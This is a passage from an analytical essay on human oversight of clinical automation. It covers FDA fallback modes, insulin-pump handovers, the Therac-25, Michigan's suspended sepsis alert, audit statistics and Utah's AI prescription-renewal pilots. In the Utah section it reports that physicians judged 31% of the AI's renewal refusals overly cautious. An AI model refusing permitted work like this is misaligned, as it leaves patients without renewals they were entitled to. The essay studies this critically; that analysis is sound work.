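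Both documents call it fallback mode when a device detects a fault and stops controlling the treatment. In the guidance's example, a sensor disconnects from a device that is giving a drug. The device notifies the user and continues the drug at a preset rate. This is called open-loop operation because the rate no longer responds to the patient. The screen should show how much drug the patient has already received, the recent vital signs, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem.

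Returning to automatic control needs a handover too. The device should prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime, so that it doesn't give the same dose again.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers consider the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls, and verify that users can do what the fallback mode requires. It doesn't set a response time, and a single figure would make little sense for such different devices. A fallback mode that is safe for two minutes would be adequate for a nurse beside a ventilator, who might respond in half a minute, but not for a person asleep at home, who might take ten minutes to wake, find the pump and understand the message.

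For alarms, the guidance refers to a second standard, IEC 60601-1-8. The guidance also describes how a ventilator that keeps adding oxygen can hold a patient's blood oxygen at a normal level while the lungs deteriorate. The blood-oxygen alarm stays silent, and staff may not have to take over until the ventilator has no more oxygen to add. The device should therefore display how much treatment it is giving and warn staff if it has been at its maximum for longer than expected.

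Manufacturers can also limit what the algorithm may do before anyone needs to intervene. The guidance suggests caps on the dose, how fast it changes, and the total given, including any drug that has not yet taken effect. An anaesthesia machine, for example, should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, the level in air.

The guidance gives no specific recommendations on the machine-learning aspects of these devices. The agency asks manufacturers to describe the model and its training, and to discuss their test plans with it. A preset drug rate works the same way whether engineers wrote the controller or trained it on data. A loose sensor is relatively easy to detect, but detecting that a learned controller is failing may be harder because its normal behaviour is more difficult to specify.

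### How people leave automatic insulin delivery

Automated insulin delivery provides the best evidence on handover, because many thousands of people switch between automatic and manual control at home. Engineers design the controllers in the main commercial systems with established control methods rather than machine learning in the usual sense, although some systems adapt their settings to the user each day. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* lists model predictive control as one of the main types. It uses a model of the body to forecast glucose and choose a dose. These systems therefore provide evidence about what happens when a person takes over from an algorithm, but little evidence about how learned controllers fail.

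Da Silva, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*, analysed data from 4,120 users of an insulin pump made by Medtronic, which employs most of the authors. Users spent 94% of the time under automatic control and left it 0.9 times a week on average. Users started slightly more than half of these exits, and the system started the rest. The data don't show why users left or whether they were right to, so they can't provide a rate of wrongful overrides. They also don't include episodes of severe low glucose or ketoacidosis, the outcomes that matter most after a bad handover.

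Many exits have ordinary causes. In the pivotal trial of the same kind of system, *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, common causes included a missed sensor calibration and an expired sensor. About a quarter of exits happened overnight. A pump could prevent some of these by warning the user before bedtime that the sensor will expire during the night.

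Older systems handed over control more often. Children in *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system* had about five exits a week, although the number fell with practice. *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart in the Medtronic 670G*, a trial of two insulins in an earlier Medtronic pump, lists the reasons for 1,194 exits. Users caused about 15% by disabling automatic mode or suspending the pump. High glucose caused 30%, and another 28% came after the algorithm had spent hours at its highest or lowest permitted rate. The remaining 27% had no identified cause. The earlier pump thus often returned control when the user's glucose was already hard to manage, which is a poor time for a handover.

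An evening of manual insulin control seems likely to do most people fairly little harm, provided they know they have to take over. In *Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery versus conventional insulin pump therapy*, adults whose diabetes was already well controlled spent 76.2% of the time in the target glucose range with automation and 65.6% with their usual pump, a difference of about two and a half hours a day. The review *Closed-loop systems* reports gains from other trials, such as 7 percentage points in older children and adolescents and 12 in young children.

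Averages can hide rare emergencies. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks* reports two episodes of severe low glucose during the period when participants had automated delivery. Both happened while the system was not operating, an hour after it lost its wireless connection to the pump. Before the connection failed, the algorithm had already suspended insulin because it predicted low glucose. Both people had a history of not noticing low glucose, so they were badly placed to take over. The lost connection does not fully explain the episodes, because one person had been unusually active that day and the other had probably received too much insulin while changing the infusion set. But counting these episodes against automation would be misleading, because automation was off when they occurred.

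Frequent handovers can also lead people to give up automation. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, children's time under automatic control fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months, and 10 of the 71 eventually stopped using it. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* reports that up to a third of users of a first-generation system stopped using the algorithm within three to six months. Their reasons included frustration with the technology, unexpectedly hard work, and problems with supplies and payment.

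Manufacturers can reduce interruptions without an obvious loss of safety. *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes a trial that compared the 670G with a newer Medtronic system in adolescents and young adults. The newer system gave fewer alerts, and patients spent more time in the target glucose range, with a similar amount of low glucose. The newer system also had a better algorithm, so the trial doesn't show what effect fewer alerts alone would have had.

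### Operators who could resume too easily

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, ran conventional software rather than AI, but its stop controls failed in a way that could happen with any automated device. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which patients received massive overdoses. Some died and others were seriously injured.

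*The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to their article, describes two ways the machine could shut itself down when it detected an error. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "treatment pause", the operator could press P to proceed with the same settings, up to five times before the machine required a reset. Many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number, and the operator's manual did not explain them.

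In one accident, the machine delivered an overdose, then displayed "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause, and classed the problem as low priority. According to Leveson and Turner, the only explanation the operator had was a sheet that listed the malfunction as a "dose input 2" error.

Operators had reasons to carry on. One who was involved in an overdose testified that malfunction messages were common and mostly had nothing to do with patient safety. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The first operator had also been told in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

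In terms of the stopping rule, the operators were probably right that *p* was low, but they had been misled about *F*. Even if only 1 message in 1,000 meant an overdose, it would be worth halting treatment to investigate every message, as long as an overdose was more than 1,000 times as harmful as the delay. A fatal overdose seems clearly more than 1,000 times as harmful as a half-hour delay, but this is a judgement, because *The Operator Interface* gives no measurement of how the interruptions affected patients. A long gap in a course of radiotherapy would need separate evidence.

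The manufacturer's later changes relied less on the operator. Leveson and Turner describe one of them, a hardware circuit that detected an unsafe level of radiation and shut off the beam after a single pulse. The circuit worked independently of the software and didn't require an operator to interpret a message first. This strongly supports automatic stops where the harm is extreme and the beam can be shut off safely. It also shows that a halt protects the patient only if the machine is hard to restart before someone has found the cause.

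### A hospital that switched off its sepsis alert

In April 2020, three to four weeks after the University of Michigan's hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital's committee for clinical AI took the Epic Sepsis Model out of use. The software estimates which patients are developing sepsis, and nurses had reported that it was producing too many alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter co-written by the committee's chair, explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

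Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later measured the rise in alerts across four health systems, including Michigan's. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients in hospital fell 35%. The share of patients who set off an alert each day therefore rose from 9% to 21%.

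The nurses were right that there were more alerts, but the study did not evaluate whether the alerts were less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Finlayson and colleagues treat the episode as a clear failure of the model. Wong and colleagues are more cautious and point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of staff.

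The suspension was reasonable even without proof that the model had failed. Staff could still look for sepsis in the usual ways, and researchers had not shown that such warning systems reliably improved patients' outcomes. Stopping the alert therefore probably did little harm, so a modest chance that the model had failed was enough to justify the decision. If the alert had been the only way to find septic patients, the committee would have needed much better evidence, or a replacement ready that day.

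The alerts seem to have resumed at some point. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its study sites, including Michigan, used the original model for live alerts until they adopted its successor, which Michigan did in late 2024. When set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the successor was correct for 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged, depending on the hospital, compared with 7% to 14% for the original model. False alarms were therefore common even without a pandemic, and a hospital deciding whether to resume alerts after a suspension should compare its false alarm rate with that ordinary level instead of expecting almost none.

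The two cases support different rules about staff judgement. Therac-25 operators had learned from experience to dismiss warnings, so a machine that stopped without their help was safer. In Michigan, nurses noticed a change in the software's behaviour and the hospital acted on their reports. The nurses had a much easier task, because too many alerts are obvious to the people who receive them. If the model had instead started to miss septic patients, the problem might have gone unreported for months.

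### Who may order a stop, and who answers for a wrong one

*The Law of Stop* (2026) by Perez, a law professor, argues that a stop button is not enough, because someone must also have the authority to use it and know what evidence justifies using it. He starts with the emergency button on an escalator, which anyone may press. In February 2026, a man was caught at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. He died ten days later. But stopping an escalator without cause can also injure the people on it.

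Who may stop a clinical AI system should depend on what stopping it does. Anyone treating a patient should be able to halt a radiation beam, because a few minutes' delay does little harm and an overdose may be fatal. Whoever switches a ventilator from automatic to manual control should be able to set the oxygen. Turning off a sepsis alert across a hospital affects patients whom the person at the bedside never sees, so a committee is better placed to decide, provided it can meet the same day. Finlayson and colleagues divide the work similarly, with frontline staff reporting suspicious behaviour by the system and the governance team making reporting easy, investigating, and telling the person who reported it what happened.

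The evidence required should also depend on the kind of decision. One credible sign of an overdose is enough to stop a beam. Withdrawing a system from service usually requires a pattern, such as a week of unusual alerts, unless a single failure was very serious. Before a restart, someone should have identified the cause or tested the system on enough cases to show that the fault has gone; the absence of a new error message is not enough. Where possible, this person should not be the operator who has patients waiting. The logs that the FDA recommends would help, because they record mode changes and clinicians' interventions as well as the device's readings.

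Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a running system. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. He also examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm of all kinds and found that the system was not stopped in about 80% of them. In cases of physical harm where a stop was relevant but did not happen, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system. Two language models coded the incidents, many of which may not resemble clinical ones, so the figures are only a rough guide to clinical devices.

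Perez argues that talk of a "kill switch" hides several issues, including who is responsible for a wrongful stop. Article 14 requires a stop that leaves the system in a safe state but doesn't assign responsibility for a mistaken one. Under ordinary negligence law, a court would presumably ask whether the clinician acted reasonably given what they knew at the time.

That would be a sensible standard, because many correct decisions to stop will turn out to have been false alarms. At a threshold of 20%, four out of five stops made right at the threshold interrupt a system that was working properly. If a hospital disciplines nurses for those stops, they will wait until they are nearly certain, which may be too late for a patient whose system is failing. It would be fairer to hold the manufacturer responsible if a halt leaves the patient without a safe fallback or the alarm gives misleading information,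 and the hospital if nobody on duty could run the backup. The person who stopped the system should be responsible if they ignored clear information on the screen, such as a notice that the patient had no other supply of insulin.

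## Whether checks before and after operation can replace live supervision

If nobody can correct a system's errors in time, a hospital can still test the system before use and review its output afterwards. COCIR recommends this for devices such as its eye-surgery robot, and laboratories already combine tested rules with automatic release of results. These checks can replace a supervisor only if they keep harmful errors rare or find them while somebody can still correct them.

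### Testing before anyone relies on the system

Clinical validation compares a system's outputs with a reference standard, usually on past patients' records. It puts nobody at risk and can cover thousands of cases, but the records come from particular scanners, wards and years, which may differ from those in which the system will be used.

A silent trial is closer to practice. The hospital runs the system on current patients and records its outputs, but hides them from clinicians so that they can't affect care. *The silent trial* describes such a trial of a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. The model started with an AUC of 0.90, meaning that it gave a blocked kidney a higher risk score than an unblocked one 90% of the time. In the silent trial, its AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

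The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the format of the images had all shifted. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent-trial data. If the hospital had skipped the silent trial and relied on live supervision, doctors would have received worthless predictions about their patients. A doctor who sees only a few such infants each month might not have noticed the problem for a long time.

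Silent trials can also expose mistakes in how researchers chose their test patients. *DEPLOYR*, a paper on running models inside hospital record systems, warns of test sets that exclude patients for reasons nobody could know when the model made its prediction, such as a move to another hospital the next day. The working system can't leave these patients out, so it may do worse than the test suggested.

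*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, recommends that silent trials measure accuracy and also check for missing data, slow responses, poor results in particular groups, and types of patients the model wasn't built for.

Even a long trial can miss rare errors. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, researchers silently ran a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay in hospital. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the trial covered 1,052 admissions in six months. An error that affects 1 in 1,000 patients would appear about once in a trial of that size, and quite possibly not at all.

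Silent trials also can't show how clinicians will respond to the outputs or whether patients will benefit. *AI as an intervention* recommends prospective trials for measuring benefit, ideally randomised, although they are expensive. Clinicians' responses matter less for a system that will work alone. If someone later establishes the right answers, a silent trial can compare the AI alone with the clinicians alone on the same patients, which most studies of supervision don't do.

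There is no standard way to run a silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 scoping review, cites Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found widely varying terms and reporting, and no formal guidance for silent evaluation in healthcare. A vendor's claim that a product passed a silent trial therefore means little unless the hospital knows how long the trial ran, which patients it covered and what result would have counted as failure.

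Hospitals can also limit which patients a system handles. A laboratory might exclude dialysis patients from automatic release of potassium results. But the limit works only if the software can identify them, so it fails for a patient whose dialysis clinic keeps separate records.

Updates raise the same questions after the system is in use. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. The plan covers changes to the software but not a hospital's purchase of a new scanner, so the hospital still needs to repeat its own tests after buying one.

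### Finding errors after the outputs take effect

Suppose a laboratory automatically releases 1,000 results a day and audits a random 5% of them, so staff recheck 50. Assume for now that the auditors recognise every error. They will find an average of 0.5 errors a day if 1% of results are wrong, and 1.5 if a fault raises the error rate to 3%.

A single day's count is too noisy to be useful, since the auditors would find no errors on about one day in five even with the fault. Over 10 days, they would expect 5 errors normally and 15 with the fault. If the laboratory investigates whenever they find 10 or more, it will investigate after about 93% of 10-day periods with the fault and about 3% of those without it. But over 10 days with the fault, the laboratory will have released about 200 more wrong results than usual.

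To get the same reliability with a different audit share, the laboratory still has to recheck about 500 results. A larger audit gets there sooner:

| Audit share | Days to recheck 500 results | Extra errors released by then | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 10 | 200 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 5 | 100 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 2 | 40 | 5.8 |

Auditors miss errors too. If they recognise only half, they will find an average of 7.5 errors in the 10 days after the fault, and the alarm will sound 22% of the time. The laboratory could lower the alarm threshold to 6 errors, which would raise detection to about 76% and false alarms to about 4%. But it would first have to measure how many errors its auditors miss, for example by planting some. Changing the alarm would not help catch a mislabelled tube if the auditor sees only the same plausible numbers as the software.

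A random audit is also poor at finding faults that affect few patients. If dialysis patients supply 1% of the results and half of theirs start to come out wrong, the overall error rate rises from 1% to about 1.5%. The alarm would again sound only about 22% of the time, though the fault could be very dangerous for those patients. The laboratory could audit a larger share of dialysis results, but only if it had thought of that group beforehand.

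Outcome tracking depends less on the auditors' judgement. If software reports a scan as normal and the patient turns out to have cancer a year later, the hospital has good evidence of a miss. But that evidence arrives late, and only if the patient returns to the same hospital or one that shares records with it. Treatment can also hide whether the software was right. When a patient with a sepsis alert gets antibiotics and stays well, the alert may have saved them or may have been false. *DEPLOYR* suggests comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold, who are nearly alike except that only those above it trigger the alert.

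Drift detection gives earlier warning because it doesn't require outcome data. Staff or software watch for changes in the incoming data, such as the patients' ages, or in the outputs, such as the share of patients who set off an alert. This could have caught the changes in age and image format that caused the kidney model to fail. But it can raise a false alarm when the patients have changed and the model still works well, as may have happened with some of Michigan's sepsis alerts. It can also miss a change in what the data mean. If a new virus causes the same symptoms as the one it replaces but needs different treatment, the data will look normal while the recommendations are wrong.

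Post-market surveillance gathers evidence from many hospitals, so it can find faults too rare for any one of them to notice. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) compares the duties under the two EU laws. Both require manufacturers to plan surveillance, collect data, and investigate serious incidents. Only the MDR requires them to report a statistically significant rise in non-serious incidents, which might reveal a fault before it seriously injures anyone. The AI Act requires more human oversight and record-keeping. Shojaei and colleagues also found limited guidance on software updates.

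Manufacturers depend on hospitals for most of this evidence. Somebody has to notice an error, suspect the software and report it. If no clinician looks at individual outputs, fewer people can do this, so removing live supervision can weaken the surveillance meant to replace it.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing how much it can reduce doctors' role in renewing prescriptions. The state waived some of its prescribing rules, so since January 2026 residents have been able to renew prescriptions for $4 through an AI system made by Doctronic. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then renews the prescription or passes the patient to one of the company's doctors.

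The system handles about 190 drugs. It may not start new treatments, change existing ones or renew controlled substances, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state's page on the pilot. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, explains that pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the state end the arrangement at any time and for any reason.

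The evidence before launch was thin. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports the company's claim that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a company paper, not independently reviewed, in which the AI's diagnoses matched doctors' in 80% of 500 telehealth consultations. Neither figure measures whether the system can identify unsafe renewals.

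Utah therefore relies on doctors' review at the start and reduces it in stages. Two other companies have similar arrangements: Legion, which also renews prescriptions, and Nolla, whose AI prescribes eight acne creams and gels. The Utah Department of Commerce describes Legion's stages, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes Nolla's.

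| Pilot | Doctor reviews before the prescription goes out | Doctor reviews afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 | Next 1,000, then little or no routine review; or a 10% sample straight away (accounts differ) |
| Legion | First 250, with agreement above 98% | Next 1,000, with agreement above 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients weekly, then at least 10% monthly |

Sources disagree on how many of Doctronic's renewals would be reviewed after the first 250. Healthesystems says all renewals for the next 1,000 patients would be, whereas a co-founder told Fortune (2026) that the company would check a random 10%. Sources also disagree on whether the 250 applies to the whole pilot or to each group of medicines. This matters a lot for safety, because reviewing 250 renewals of blood-pressure tablets would not show whether the system renews blood thinners safely.

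To pass the first stage of its test, Legion can have at most 4 disagreements with doctors in 250 requests. A system whose decisions doctors would dispute 3% of the time would pass about one time in eight. It would almost certainly fail the second stage, but by then about 30 patients might have received a decision that a doctor would have disputed.

### What the Utah results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises the results for the first five months, which Doctronic's own physicians produced. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

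The 97% is generous to the AI because second physicians reviewed only the renewals to which the first physician had objected. If they had reviewed the approvals too and objected to just 5% of them, both physicians would have supported only about 86% of the AI's renewals. But second physicians sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, so many of the first objections may have delayed sound renewals. Whether that review was worthwhile depends on the drug. A few days' delay in a cholesterol tablet does little harm, but an unsafe renewal of a blood thinner could cause serious bleeding.

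The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those decisions overly cautious. The company says it can adjust the system to approve more. That would help some patients but might also let through more unsafe renewals. The earlier agreement rates would no longer apply to the adjusted system, so the state should restart the count of reviewed cases after such a change.

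Later figures come from the company's reports to the state, which journalists at KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI in 13 cases flagged for safety concerns. If those cases were all among the renewals the AI completed, they would make up more than 2% of them.

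Doctronic reports no adverse events, but 600 renewals without a serious injury would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 200. Doctors were also reviewing the AI's decisions during at least most of this period. When the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension in April, officials refused on the grounds that a physician reviewed every decision, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The pilot was still in that first phase in August, so its results provide little evidence about what happens when doctors no longer review every decision.

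The physicians may also have lacked information they needed. Some drugs on the list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests for safe use. Nonalgorithmic cites an article by Jaiswal and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine* noting that public materials don't show that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes. The physicians judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed the same danger as the AI. Access to the patient's record might solve this problem, but more frequent review wouldn't.

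Independent checks came late. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. The state has since begun a review with ten volunteer clinicians. In October, it announced three new pilots and a network of outside evaluators, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Two of the new companies need regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight, according to HealthDay. Requiring approval is safer than reducing oversight automatically after a fixed number of cases, if the regulators look at independent results.

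Federal rules have filled few of these gaps. The FDA regulates medical devices, including AI that directly affects treatment, while states regulate who may practise medicine. Doctronic regards its AI as part of medical practice, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that the FDA said the pilot was outside its purview. In an Associated Press report that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished in July, an FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. The system therefore reached patients without FDA review, so its contract with the state has to provide for much of the checking that such a review would have involved.

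The contract requires the company to submit monthly reports on approvals, refusals and agreement with physicians, and to report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". But a patient who bleeds three weeks later may go to a hospital that doesn't know about Doctronic, and the company may never learn of the harm. The state also exempted the company from the usual duty to keep each patient's medical record, according to Nonalgorithmic, which could make it harder for an auditor to find out what went wrong.

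### Sending only some cases to a person

Selective referral keeps live supervision for the cases most likely to need it. Shojaei and colleagues describe an AI that reads MRI scans for prostate cancer. If it is highly confident that a scan shows no significant cancer, its output becomes the final diagnosis. Radiologists read all other scans, including those with likely cancer and those the AI classifies as "no cancer" with less confidence. The researchers cite a 12.5% reduction in radiologists' workload from this kind of triage.

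To set the threshold, a hospital can rank past scans by the AI's cancer score and count how many cancers it would miss at each level. It also needs to know how many of these cancers radiologists would have missed. With invented figures for 1,000 scans, of which 250 show significant cancer:

| Scans released without a radiologist | Cancers among them | Cancers radiologists would also miss | Extra cancers missed |
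|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 300 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 500 | 30 | 9 | 21 |

The hospital might accept the first threshold and reject the third. Its decision on the second would depend on how much harm five delayed diagnoses would cause and what radiologists could do with the time saved.

Even the first row gives limited reassurance, because one cancer in 125 released scans is compatible with a true rate of about 4%. To show that fewer than 1 in 200 released scans contained cancer, the hospital would need about 600 released scans with no missed cancers. If the system released 12.5% of scans, the hospital would have to test it on about 4,800, which is more than many hospitals have.

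Cervical and breast screening provide some evidence that the approach can work. In the MAVARIC trial of cervical screening, the slides the machine marked as needing no review contained very few of the serious cases. The MASAI trial of breast screening kept much more human reading, with a 44% reduction from the usual two readings per scan to an average of about 1.1. The AI mostly replaced the second radiologist, so the trial's good results don't show that it could safely replace the first as well.

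The main danger is a confident error by the AI. If a patient has a rare tumour that looks like normal tissue in the training scans, the AI may give it a very low cancer score and release the scan. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help if the score were lower than those of most healthy patients. The hospital could have a radiologist read a random sample of released scans, which would measure how often this happens but would rarely save the patient whose tumour was missed. It could also exclude groups for whom the AI has little training data.

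*AI-Instigated Human Oversight* (Roy, 2026) proposes that the AI itself should call for a person. The system measures the uncertainty of its prediction, checks whether the case fits the clinical context, and looks for signs that it is pursuing the wrong goal. If any of these checks raises concern, it passes the decision to a person, who keeps final authority. The context check might catch some errors that the system makes with high confidence, for instance by detecting a prostate implant unlike anything in the training data.

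But Roy presents an architecture and its mathematics without testing them on clinical cases. The proposal also relies on the AI to recognise its own failure, which is hardest when the necessary information is missing. Utah's system could not refer a patient on the basis of an abnormal blood test it never received. A separate monitor built from different data would be more independent, although it could miss some of the same problems.

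### When an audit should bring the supervisor back

Hospitals may not carry out these checks as well as the people who design them assume. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many papers calling for clear ownership, reporting channels and procedures for retiring models, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, change or withdraw models in routine practice. COCIR's confidence in review after sale therefore depends partly on work that hospitals may not be doing.

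The laboratory in the audit example could instead have a supervisor check all 1,000 daily results before release. Suppose the supervisor corrects 60% of errors but introduces errors into 1% of correct results. When the AI's error rate is 1%, supervision would raise daily errors from 10 to about 14. During the fault, when the rate is 3%, it would lower them from 30 to about 22. If all errors did equal harm, constant supervision would be worthwhile only if the fault were present at least about a third of the time.

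Live supervision would make more sense if it began when the audit alarm sounded and ended once staff had found and fixed the cause. The laboratory would need people with recent practice who could start at short notice. Checking 1,000 results a day at 30 seconds each would take over eight hours. This would still not help the patients whose results went out before the alarm.

Replacing live supervision with checks before and after operation also depends on high volume and on errors that somebody can correct later. A radiotherapy department that plans treatment for five patients a day would need 100 days to collect 500 audited plans, even if it audited every one. By then, some patients with a misplaced outline would have finished treatment.
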